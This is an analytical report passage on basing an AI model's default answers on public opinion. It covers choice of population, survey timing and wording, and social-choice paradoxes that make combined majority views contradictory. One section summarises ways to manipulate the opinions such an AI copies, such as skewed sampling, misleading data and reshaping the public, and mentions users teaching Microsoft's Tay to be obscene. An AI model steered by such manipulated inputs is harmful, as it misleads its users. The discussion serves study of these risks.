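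Any company's models can behave differently from its written policy. OpenAI's participants broadly endorsed the company's principle of objectivity in 2025. But when Stray and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 the following year, its default replies scored 12 points higher with liberals than with conservatives, the widest gap among the five models tested.

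## Which population counts

OpenAI recruited a third of the participants in its 2025 consultation from the United States, and Stray and colleagues recruited only Americans. A developer who wanted to copy public opinion would also have to choose a population and defend that choice, because "the average person" depends on which people are averaged. The population could be everyone alive, all adults, one country's citizens, the assistant's users, the raters who supply its training data, or the people its answers affect.

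### One question, many publics

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The countries differed more on homosexuality than on almost any other behaviour (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*). The table gives the survey's figures for three countries, along with estimates for larger populations that combine its results with rounded population figures and other surveys.

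| Reference population | Share who call homosexuality morally unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 96% |
| 28 countries with two-thirds of the world's people, weighted by population | about 62% |
| Pew's 25 countries, weighted by population | about 52% |
| United States | 39% |
| Pew's 25 countries, each counted equally | 35% |
| ChatGPT's users | roughly 32% to 35% |
| Germany | 5% |

The two figures for Pew's 25 countries come from the same answers, but they differ because India, Indonesia and Nigeria, where most people condemn homosexuality, have more than half of the 25 countries' combined population. A headline "global average" can therefore be far from the opinion of humanity as a whole. Ipsos (2025), a polling company, warns that the 26-country average in its own survey on LGBT issues ignores population size and doesn't represent a total.

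Pew's survey also left out China, Pakistan and Russia. For those countries, Our World in Data's *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world's largest countries* uses a different survey, in which people rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10. The share answering 4 or lower was 83% in China, 91% in Pakistan and 75% in Russia. Adding these three countries raises the weighted figure to about 62%. The total is approximate because the two surveys ask different questions, but the majority would be hard to overturn. Most of humanity would condemn homosexuality even if only a little over a quarter of the people in all the remaining countries did.

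ChatGPT's users are less likely than the world's population to think homosexuality is wrong. Market estimates for October 2026 put about 18% of its visits in the United States and 10% in India. Weighting Pew's results for the ten countries with the most visits by their share of those visits gives 32% who think it is wrong. India's share is uncertain. Early in 2026, TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* put it at 100 million of about 800 million weekly users, or one in eight. But even if India sent nearly as many visits as the United States, the figure would rise only to 35%. An assistant that copied the world's majority would therefore tell its users that homosexuality is wrong when about two-thirds of them don't think so.

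The choice of population matters less on some other questions. In each of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, at least half of adults call extramarital affairs unacceptable, so a default that copied the majority view would give the same answer for any of them. A default that copied the spread of opinion would still vary, because the share is 53% in France and 92% in Indonesia.

### Everyone, adults or citizens

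Counting everyone alive fits the argument for an equal say best, since it excludes no one by birthplace. But India and China hold more than a third of humanity, so opinion there would often settle the answer for people who live under other laws and customs. It is also hard to do, because pollsters mostly interview adults. A developer who wanted to include children would have to guess their opinions or assume they agree with adults.

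Weighting Pew's countries by adult population instead of total population lowers the 52% figure to about 50%, because about half of Nigerians are under 18. When opinion is this close, that difference alone could change the answer of an AI that defaults to the majority view.

A country's citizens are the most familiar choice. They make laws together, pollsters know how to sample them, and an answer based on their opinions is likely to suit the place where the user lives. But national figures combine groups that can differ as much as countries do. In Greece, 40% of men but 20% of women call homosexuality unacceptable. In the United States, 59% of Protestants but 34% of Catholics call it wrong.

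Defining populations by religion instead of country wouldn't solve this. Evans and colleagues found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia consider abortion morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians, the share is 40% in Spain and 7% in Sweden. The AI would also need a rule for choosing between a person's country and their religion.

### Users

The case for copying users is that they read the answers and a company can ask them what they think. But they are a skewed sample of humanity. Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population in 2025. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of that population and Canada's was 2.9 times, while Indonesia's was 0.36 times, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. The United States accounted for 21.6% of use.

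Users aren't typical of their own countries either. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* found that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages and that men appear to use it more than women. Users' politics could differ from the national average in either direction. For example, in many countries young people are less likely than older people to condemn homosexuality, but men are more likely than women to do so.

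Company decisions also shape the user population. OpenAI doesn't operate in China, Russia, Iran or four other countries, so its user base excludes two of the large populations that lean most heavily against homosexuality. If it entered those markets, the majority view among its users could change even if nobody changed their mind. The mix of users is already changing. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

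A default that offends some users may also look more popular a year later because those users have left. A developer who then surveyed the remaining users would take their approval as evidence that the default was right.

### The people who rate the answers

Most developers have never tried to copy raters' opinions, but raters influence an assistant's answers through preference training. Until recently, there were very few raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, compares the people behind several early and widely known studies of training on human feedback. In one study, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Another employed 40 people. Of the 19 who answered questions about themselves, 22% were in the Philippines and 22% in Bangladesh. Two other studies each drew everyone from a single country, one from the United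 Kingdom and the other from the United States.

PRISM was an attempt to represent a wider range of people. Its participants, whose instructions to an AI Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analysed, talked with 21 language models on subjects of their choosing, including controversial ones, and rated the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They were far more varied than the earlier raters, but 65% were White, 2.1% were Muslim and 0.3% (five people) were Hindu. More than four in ten were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because those were the only countries where the researchers could recruit a sample that matched the census. Nineteen were born in Nigeria, but none lived there.

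The size and makeup of the group affect the result. Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation in which a randomly drawn group of participants chose the model it liked best on average, and everyone then had to use it. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. The American sample as a whole did worse when 100 American men chose than when 100 people drawn from the full sample did. When 100 White Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole population was slightly higher than when a representative hundred chose, but non-White people did worse.

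No choice satisfied most people. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others. The simulation measured which models people liked, not their moral opinions, so it can't show how a panel would affect an answer about homosexuality. Raters have no special claim to settle that question anyway, since a company hired them because they were available.

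### Who has standing

Every population discussed so far consists of living people who could be surveyed. Baum says a group has "standing" if its views count when an AI takes its ethics from society, and thinks several other groups may deserve it.

Children are the easiest to include. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum suggests that leaving them out may do little harm if their parents count, because parents care about their children's future. Counting parents protects children's interests better than it represents their opinions. Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of LGBT people than their elders, so a parent's opinion on that subject can conflict with the child's.

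Future generations are harder to include. They could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, and people tend to give less weight to distant events than to present ones. An assistant that copied living people's views on climate policy or the use of scarce resources could therefore neglect everyone who comes later. Since nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, a living person would have to speak for them, and somebody would have to choose that person.

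Animals raise the same difficulty. Eating meat affects them directly, but the hundred raters who judged its acceptability in this report's running example were all people. In *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, Evans and Corichi (2026) found that 4% of US adults call eating meat morally wrong, 41% call it acceptable and 54% say it isn't a moral issue. An assistant that copied them would hardly treat eating meat as an ethical question. Baum imagines farm robots that continue the mistreatment of livestock if they learn their values only from people, but decide to free the animals if they learn from them too. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they would still have to guess how it would rate eating meat.

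Some living people may deserve less standing than others. An AI that gives everyone a say also gives one to sadists and murderers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they quickly taught it to be obscene. Several democracies bar convicted criminals from voting, and a developer could make a similar exclusion. But the developer would then have to define who is unfit, and such definitions change. Baum cites the philosopher Michel Foucault's history of how ideas of madness have shifted. American psychiatrists, for example, officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A 1970 rule excluding people with mental disorders could have excluded gay people from a survey on whether homosexuality was wrong.

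Baum also considers whether AI systems should count. If an advanced system deserved a say, its owner could make enough copies of it to outvote humanity. But refusing it a say only because it might win would resemble apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

### Who decides who decides

If the public is to settle these disputes, somebody has to choose the first voters, as Baum points out. Suppose a developer polls people on whether its assistant should follow world opinion or national opinion. A world poll would draw over a third of its sample from India and China, while Americans polled alone may well prefer an assistant that follows Americans. The choice of population could therefore decide the result, and holding a poll to make that choice would require choosing another population first, and so on without end.

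Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem, and Baum compares standing to it, citing a 2005 paper by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The political theorist Frederick Whelan named the problem in 1983, in an essay arguing that democratic procedures can't determine their own electorate. Most countries inherit their borders from wars, treaties and accidents of history, and their citizens vote within them. An AI company has no inherited border, so it has to choose which people to count.

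A leading answer is the all-affected principle, which Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970). It holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Baum illustrates its appeal with a driverless car that learns how to drive from its occupants. The car may go fast, because the occupants save time while other people breathe the exhaust. Baum cites a study in which a car's energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how its software drove. Under the principle, pedestrians and neighbours would count as well.

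For a chat assistant, the principle would count many people who never use it. An answer about homosexuality affects the person who asks and also the gay son or colleague whom that person treats differently afterwards, and such people may live anywhere. Whelan pointed out that the principle would require a new electorate for each decision, and that someone would have to decide who is affected before each vote. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected also depends on which options are under consideration, so a consistent version would give nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything. That would bring the developer back to world opinion, where a majority condemns homosexuality and the people most affected by the answer are a small minority. Some theorists would give people more weight the more a decision affects them, which would help but requires a measure of how much each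 person has at stake.

A competing principle is that everyone bound by a rule should have a say in it. This suits laws, which people must obey. But an AI's default binds nobody, since users can override it or ignore the reply, so on this principle the public has little claim to set it.

A developer can't avoid the boundary problem, but it can find out how much the choice of population matters by calculating the answer for several defensible populations and publishing all the results. If the results agree, as on extramarital affairs, the choice is unimportant. If they disagree, as on homosexuality, an assistant that presents one of them as "what people think" is giving an answer that depends on whom the developer chose to count.

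### When the poll was taken, and what it asked

Once the population is chosen, its opinions still have to be measured, and they change over time. According to Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States*, the share of Americans who thought homosexuality was never or rarely justified fell from 75% in 1984 to 28% in 2022, and the British share fell from 61% to 15%. MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* reports that 62% of South Africans were against homosexuality in 2013 and 49% in 2025. An assistant that relied on the 2013 survey would treat opposition to homosexuality as the majority opinion in South Africa, when it no longer is.

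Public opinion can become less tolerant over time. Between 2004 and 2022, the share of Indians who thought homosexuality was rarely or never justified rose from 52% to 65%. The share who call divorce wrong also rose, from 53% around 2013 to 65% in 2025, while in Kenya it fell from 59% to 30%. A developer can't correct an old survey by assuming that opinion has become more tolerant since.

Years also pass between surveys. The figures for China, Pakistan and Russia combine two projects, one that surveys people about every five years and another that does so every nine. In Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025), results labelled 2022 include interviews from as early as 2017.

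Wording can matter as much as time. The Advocate, an American LGBT magazine, reports that 72% of Americans told Pew Research Center in 2019 that society should accept homosexuality. In 2025, only 23% called it morally acceptable. These answers can be consistent, because another 37% said it wasn't a moral issue, and people can disapprove of something and still think society should accept it. The gap is similar in China, where 57% of respondents in Pew's *The Global Divide on Homosexuality* (2013) said society should not accept homosexuality, compared with the 83% who rated it as rarely or never justified. Replacing the 83% with the 57% in the 28-country estimate would lower the total from about 62% to about 56%.

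The list of possible answers matters too. Evans and Corichi give results for the same question from two American surveys a few weeks apart:

| Answer | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Morally wrong | 39% | 39% |
| Not a moral issue | 40% | 37% |
| Morally acceptable | 20% | 23% |

No answer had a majority, so a default that copied the most common one would have told people in March that homosexuality isn't a moral issue and in May that it is morally wrong. The lead was one or two points each time, within the surveys' margins of error, so opinion may not have changed. In both surveys about 60% of Americans did not call homosexuality wrong, but they were divided between two answers. If Pew had offered only "wrong" and "not wrong", "not wrong" would probably have won comfortably.

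Americans have at least answered this question repeatedly. Pew asked about nine behaviours in most of the 25 countries but left pornography out of its Indian survey. A developer would probably find no poll anywhere on whether to report a cousin for tax evasion, or how much to spend on an elderly dog's surgery. The developer could ask a language model to estimate what people would say, but the assistant would then be copying that estimate instead of the public's actual answers.

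### Changing the opinions that an AI copies

Whoever can influence public opinion, or the way a company measures it, can influence an assistant that copies it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how this could happen. Baum uses "manipulation" broadly, for any action that changes society's combined values so that the result suits whoever takes it.

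Designers can skew the result most easily. They can count only people who agree with them, ask loaded questions, or group the answers to favour one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander. They can also pick whichever defensible population or method gives the result they want. For example, a designer could report the homosexuality figure for Pew's 25 countries as 35% by counting each country equally, as Ipsos does in its average, or as 52% by weighting countries by population, and could justify either choice.

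Outsiders could hack the system, deceive its designers, or feed it misleading data, and they could also change who makes up the public. In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of all living people, and a rival kills everyone in the first country so that the AI adopts the rival's values. This is far-fetched for a chat assistant, but Baum also gives a historical case of the same kind. The genocide of Indigenous peoples in the Americas reduced the number of people who hold their values, which tend to give more weight to nature and future generations. A survey that counts everyone alive today equally preserves the effect of the killing.

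Much of what changes people's values is legitimate, such as ethics teaching and the campaign for women's suffrage. Baum argues that designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and that they can't take it from society's combined values, because those are what the influence changes. For instance, a rule that counts every living adult equally gives no reason to object to murder, since the dead are no longer in the population. This is a strong objection to any proposal that uses public opinion as its only standard, but a weaker one to proposals that also set fixed limits, such as Kazeev and Phan's floor.

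An assistant can also change people's opinions without anyone intending it, as in one experiment that Stray and colleagues cite. If many people ask an assistant the same question, its answers may change the results of the next survey, which then determine its next answers.

A simple model shows how this depends on the default. Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the share of users who hold one of them. Let q be the probability that the assistant gives that answer, and let k be the share of people who ask the question in a given year and would change their minds on hearing the opposite answer. On average, the share a year later is

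p + k(q − p)

Opinion moves towards the answers the assistant gives. Under a majority default, the assistant always gives the more popular answer, so the majority grows. If 52% of people hold the view and 5% of those who disagree adopt it each year, the share rises to 54.4% after one year and about 71% after ten. A developer who checked the default against a new survey each year would find more support for it every time, although the assistant had caused the increase.

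If a distributional default copies the users themselves, q equals p, so the shares stay the same on average. The default loses this advantage if the assistant copies a different population. Suppose 5% of a country's users condemn homosexuality and the assistant copies a world population in which 62% do. With k at 5%, the share in that country rises by nearly three points in the first year and keeps rising towards 62%.

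The size of k is a guess. People who discuss a subject with friends, or who distrust chatbots, may hardly be affected, and a persuasive conversation in an experiment doesn't show how much years of ordinary use would change a country. But as long as some people are persuaded, an assistant that copies one population's opinions and is used by another will gradually make the second population more like the first.

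## How combined opinions become a view that no one holds

Even after a developer has chosen a population and surveyed it accurately, an assistant that takes the majority's answer to each question can end up with opinions that contradict one another. This can happen even if nobody in the population contradicts themselves. In other cases the opinions are consistent, but almost no one holds all of them.

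### Three majorities that can't all win

In a hypothetical example, a country's voters form three equal groups. Everyone accepts that the government can't cut taxes, maintain spending and balance the budget at once, so each group gives up a different one of these goals.

| | Cut taxes? | Keep spending the same? | Balance the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | yes | yes | no |
| Group B | yes | no | yes |
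| Group C | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (67%) | yes (67%) | yes (67%) |

An assistant with a majority default would answer yes to all three questions, the one position every voter considers impossible. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because a different pair of groups makes up the majority for each item and no group belongs to all three majorities. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, describes the same pattern among three voters who each accept two of three proposals when the budget can't cover all three.

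### Reasons that don't support the verdict

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract was valid and the defendant did something it prohibited. One judge thinks the contract was valid but the defendant did nothing it prohibited, another thinks the defendant did what it prohibited but the contract was not valid, and the third thinks both conditions were met. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable. The verdict depends on whether the court votes on each condition separately or directly on liability.

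*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) describes how three US Supreme Court justices voted in *Arizona v. Fulminante*. The court had to revise a trial if a confession was coerced and had also affected the outcome. Each of these premises had the support of two of the three justices, but only one justice accepted the conclusion that the trial had to be revised.

List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that forms views on connected questions. In their clearest example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a device that protects against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

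| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three employees reject the sacrifice, yet each reason for making it has majority support. An assistant that copied the majority view on each question would advise against the guard, but if a user asked why, it would say that the danger is serious, the guard works and the workers can afford it.

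Numerical answers can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Total output must equal output per worker multiplied by the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | Total output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
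| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's productivity and employment figures multiply to that expert's total. The median figures for productivity and employment imply a total of 2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. The first two medians come from Expert 3 and the third comes from Expert 1. The means are inconsistent too, since mean productivity of 103 thousand times mean employment of 30 million is 3,090 billion, which differs from the mean estimate of the total.

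### When majorities can clash

Majorities cannot contradict each other on just two yes-or-no questions unless some individual does, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would hold both views. Three majorities may have no member in common, as the budget example shows. More generally, Grandi proves that if an odd number of people each give answers that satisfy a set of restrictions, issue-by-issue majority voting will always satisfy them too, provided they can be broken down into restrictions that each involve at most two questions. Otherwise it can fail.

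This protection is of limited use to a developer because it requires the same people to answer both questions, and polls on different topics usually have different respondents. It also requires more than half of people to choose each answer. Two answers that are the most common with only 40% each may have no supporters in common, so a majority default that falls back on the most common answer when there is no majority can contradict itself on just two questions.

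### What the impossibility theorems assume

A better rule than majority voting might seem to be the remedy. List and Pettit prove that no rule can satisfy three modest-looking conditions and always produce a combined view that is complete (it takes a side on every question), consistent and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from the rest). The conditions are:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual views, provided each person's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
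- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds a view, only how many people do.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all questions alike, and decides each one only from people's answers to that question.

The example of the three judges shows why. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" each have the support of two judges. Anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat these statements alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, even though it has rejected each separately. The proof extends to any larger odd number of people by adding pairs with opposite views. With an even number, the proof uses a tie instead.

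Dietrich and List extend the result to answers of any kind, including numbers. Their theorem covers any set of questions in which three or more answers can be inconsistent together even though any smaller selection of them is consistent. For such questions, no rule for combining opinions meets all six conditions below.

| Condition | What it requires | What giving it up costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule accepts any combination of consistent individual views | The rule works only when people happen to disagree in a suitable pattern |
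| Collective rationality | The combined view is always consistent | The AI can contradict itself |
| Anonymity | Everyone's view counts the same | Some people have more say than others |
| Pairwise neutrality | If people are split between two whole positions, the rule favours neither because of its content | The rule leans one way, for example towards the lower figure |
| Issuewise independence | The answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question | Opinions about one thing can decide the answer about another |
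| Reinforcement monotonicity | If one more person adopts the combined view, it stays the same | Agreeing with the combined view can change it |

Averaging fails the last condition. If half a group answers 10 and the other half answers 20, the average is 15. If someone then changes their answer from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15.

Dietrich and List find the first four conditions hard to abandon and the last two more open to question. Ignoring the experts' views on productivity and employment seems odd, for instance, when working out their view of total output. But any rule that accepts all consistent views and breaks either of the last two conditions gives some people an opportunity to shift the result by misreporting their opinions. Someone who thinks an average is too low can raise it by exaggerating. Nobody can pull a median towards their own opinion this way, because a person already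 above the middle stays above it however far they exaggerate. If the public knew that a popular assistant copied a certain survey, campaign groups would have a reason to look for such opportunities.

Contradictions can also fade as the group grows, but only under demanding assumptions. Dietrich and List prove that the median converges on the truth in larger and larger groups if every question has a true answer, people judge independently, and each person is less than 50% likely to overestimate the answer and less than 50% likely to underestimate it. True answers can't contradict one another, so the combined view becomes consistent. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic even for factual questions, and contested questions have no agreed answer to converge on.

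### Rankings that go round in a circle

Condorcet, whose jury theorem supports the wise-crowd argument, also discovered that majority preferences can form a loop. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the patients who might receive a donated kidney.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Sickest | Waited longest | Would live longest |
| Group B | Waited longest | Would live longest | Sickest |
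| Group C | Would live longest | Sickest | Waited longest |

Groups A and C put the sickest patient ahead of the one who has waited longest. Groups A and B put the one who has waited longest ahead of the one who would live longest. Groups B and C put the one who would live longest ahead of the sickest. Whichever patient an assistant recommends, two-thirds of people would prefer the same other patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that this is another form of the discursive dilemma, since a majority supports each of the three judgments but they can't all belong to one ranking.

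In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one public ranking, and showed that none of them can do all of the following:

- accept any rankings that people might have;
- always produce a complete ranking without loops;
- rank one option above another whenever everybody does;
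- decide between two options only from how people rank those two;
- avoid having a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

One way out of Arrow's theorem is to limit the rankings that the rule must handle. This is more promising than dropping the unanimity condition, which would allow a developer to impose its own ranking on everyone and so defeat the purpose of copying the public. For example, if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences can't form a loop. With an odd number of people, the median person's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. This is a strong argument for making the median person's view the default on questions about amounts, but it doesn't apply to the kidney question, which has no median.

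Most voting rules violate the fourth condition, including the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Choosing the most common favourite, which a majority default sometimes has to do, also violates it. The *Social Choice Theory* entry gives an example in which option x wins because 34% of voters put it first, while the other 66% put it last but are split between y and z.

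Nobody knows exactly how often real opinions form loops. If every possible ranking were equally likely, loops would become more common as the numbers of people and options grew. With three options and a very large public, they would occur about 9% of the time. But people's rankings aren't random, and even small regular patterns can make loops much less likely. The theorems show that a developer can't rule out a contradiction in advance, but they don't imply that most sets of survey results contain one.

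### Consistent but rare

An assistant that copies the majority view on every question can end up with a combination of opinions that almost nobody holds, even if those opinions are consistent with each other. Suppose a survey asks ten yes-or-no questions, 60% of people hold the majority view on each, and knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their other answers. Then only about 0.6% of people (0.6^10), or one in 165, hold all ten majority views.

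That person's combination of views is very unusual, but it is still the most common of the 1,024 possible ones. Only 0.4% of people hold any given combination that differs from it on a single question. On average, people agree with it on six of the ten questions, and about one in six disagrees with it on more than half.

People's opinions on different issues are usually related. If the same 60% of people held every majority view, 60% would hold the full set, but if everyone were in the minority on at least one issue, the share would be zero. In a 1998 paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker reported that none of the 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters they studied was on the winning side of all 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. This is less surprising given that there are about 268 million ways to vote yes or no on 28 propositions, so 1.8 million people could cover fewer than 1% of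 them.

A person could hold and act on a rare set of views, but not a contradictory one. Rarity still matters if the developer claims that the assistant thinks like a typical person. Worse, most people may disagree with most of the combined views. In one of Grandi's examples, one voter says yes only to the first of three questions, another only to the second, a third only to the last, and two others say yes to all three. Each question gets three yes votes out of five, so the majority position is yes to everything. But three of the five voters disagree with that position on two of the three questions. If those three cared equally about the questions and had to choose between the majority position and its exact opposite, they would choose the opposite. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer) notes that a package of majority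 views can fail to win majority support even when the questions are independent.

### People who contradict themselves

List and Pettit's theorem assumes that each person's views are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The two admit that few people meet this standard, but argue that this makes the result stronger, since less orderly opinions should be even harder to combine. Because few people meet the standard, some contradictions in the survey results come from the respondents and not from the aggregation rule.

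Question wording is a common cause of contradictions in combined opinions. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% preferred the gamble. An assistant that copied these majorities would recommend caution or risk depending on how the user described the problem.

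Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily gave both answers. If one population answered both versions in those proportions, at least half would contradict themselves, because 72% and 78% must overlap by at least 50 points. No rule for combining answers can fix this, so the developer would have to decide which wording brings out people's real opinion, or conclude that they don't have one.

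Some people answer survey questions without having a settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews held with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed their answers about policy between interviews in ways that looked almost random, and Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on those issues. John Zaller argued in 1992 that people usually have several conflicting considerations in mind rather than a fixed answer, and respond with whichever comes up first.

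A median-person default can give these respondents a lot of influence. In the meat example, the fifteen people who answer 5 determine the median. Some of them may have reached a moderate view after thinking hard, while others may have picked the middle of the scale because they had never considered the question. If all fifteen had chosen "don't know" instead and the developer had left them out, the median would have moved from 5 to 9.

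### What it costs to restore consistency

A group can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. List and Pettit show that this always gives a consistent result if no combination of answers to the premises is contradictory. Dietrich and List recommend a similar method for numbers, taking the median of each basic variable and calculating the rest. The experts in their example would then forecast a total output of 2,756 billion. This method suits questions with a clear order of reasoning, and it gives the assistant reasons that support its advice.

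The drawback is that it can override what people think about the conclusion. Porello points out that in the Fulminante case, only a minority of the justices would draw the conclusion that the court as a whole draws. The employees' case goes further, because they would have to give up a pay rise that all three want to keep.

Somebody also has to decide which questions are premises. If the experts treated total output and employment as basic, they would get a productivity figure of about 111,500 euros per worker instead of 106,000. Moral questions are harder to sort because, as List and Pettit observe, one person's conclusion can be another's premise. Some people start from the belief that animals have a right to life and conclude that eating meat is wrong. Others are so sure that eating meat is acceptable that they reject the idea that animals have this right. Settling questions in a fixed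 order, and overruling any later majority that conflicts with the earlier results, has the same weakness, because someone has to choose the order. In the budget example, whichever question came last would get the answer no.

A developer can avoid ranking the questions by choosing the complete set of answers closest to everyone's. The developer lists every consistent set of answers, counts how many answers each person would have to change to reach it, and picks the set with the smallest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces these "distance-based" rules to work on combining conflicting sources of information. In the employees' case, the three employees' own positions tie for closest, and all three reject the sacrifice. In the budget example, the three groups' own positions also tie, so the rule needs a way to break ties. If the groups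 were unequal, say 40%, 35% and 25%, the largest group's position would win.

This method does not satisfy issuewise independence, so respondents may gain by misreporting their views. The outcome also depends on how the developer measures distance. If the survey split its spending question into separate questions on schools, hospitals and pensions, disagreements about spending would count three times, although nobody's opinion had changed.

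An assistant that copies one real person's full set of views will be consistent if that person is. Choosing the person is easy when people differ along a single dimension. List and Pettit consider the case in which people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question, so the phrase "median person" fits best here, and an assistant could adopt that person's opinions. There is some evidence that group discussion brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, but the people in a survey may not fit it, and those in the budget example don't.

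Without that pattern, the developer needs another way to choose the person. Appointing somebody gives up anonymity. Copying the complete set of views that the most people share preserves anonymity, but in the ten-question example only 0.6% of the population holds that set, and on a long list of questions every person might hold a different set. Picking a person at random gives everyone an equal chance, but the assistant would have to keep to the same person throughout a conversation. If it picked a new person for each budget question, it would give the impossible combination of yes to all three in about 30% of conversations.

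An assistant could also state only views that have overwhelming support. If three views clash only when taken together, requiring more than two-thirds support for each is enough to prevent a contradiction. Any three groups of that size share at least one member, so all three views could pass only if someone held all of them. The general threshold is (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of views that clash only as a whole. In the budget example, each item has exactly two-thirds support, so the assistant would have no answer to any of the three questions. With ten views, each would need more than 90%, which few contested questions reach. List and Pettit expect a group that worked this way to get very little done, though for a chat assistant, saying that people disagree may be a good reply.

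Finally, the developer could accept the contradictions. List and Pettit think this would make a group's judgments too irrational to guide action. Porello responds by changing the logic used to judge consistency. Under ordinary logic, if a majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, the group must also accept "P and Q". Porello's logic has two kinds of "and": one that needs only a majority for each part, and a stricter one that needs the same majority to accept both. Under this logic the justices' majority views count as consistent. However, a user can no longer combine two of the group's opinions and assume that the group accepts everything that ordinarily follows from them.

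Each method protects something and sacrifices something else, and no survey of opinions about taxes or meat can settle which sacrifice is best. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments moves the moral choices into the procedure, where users are less likely to notice them. (Kevin Baum is a different person from Seth Baum, who wrote *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*.)

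### Whether a chatbot needs to be consistent

A chatbot answers one question at a time, usually for people who never compare its replies. Someone who asks only whether taxes should fall will not notice that the assistant has told other users that spending should stay the same and the budget should be balanced. The assistant contradicts itself if it recommends all three policies, as a majority default would. It could report without contradiction that two-thirds of voters want lower taxes, two-thirds want the same spending and two-thirds want a balanced budget.

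Recommendations rarely stay separate for long. A user may ask for the reasons behind one, and the majority's reasons may support the opposite advice, as they do in the employees' case. Or the user may ask about taxes, spending and the budget in a single conversation. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it turns to other spending in September, it has to take both promises into account or withdraw one. A company may not feel similarly bound by what its assistant told millions of strangers. But if many of them found the advice persuasive, the public could come to expect a budget that no government could deliver.

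It seems reasonable, then, to require an assistant to be consistent within a conversation and between its recommendations and the reasons it gives for them, and to be more relaxed about replies to different users. Even this limited requirement becomes strict when the assistant has to act on its answers. If it drafts a city council's budget, the figures have to add up, so it must drop something that two-thirds of residents want, and the survey results don't show which item to drop.

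## How training on human preferences combines people's judgments

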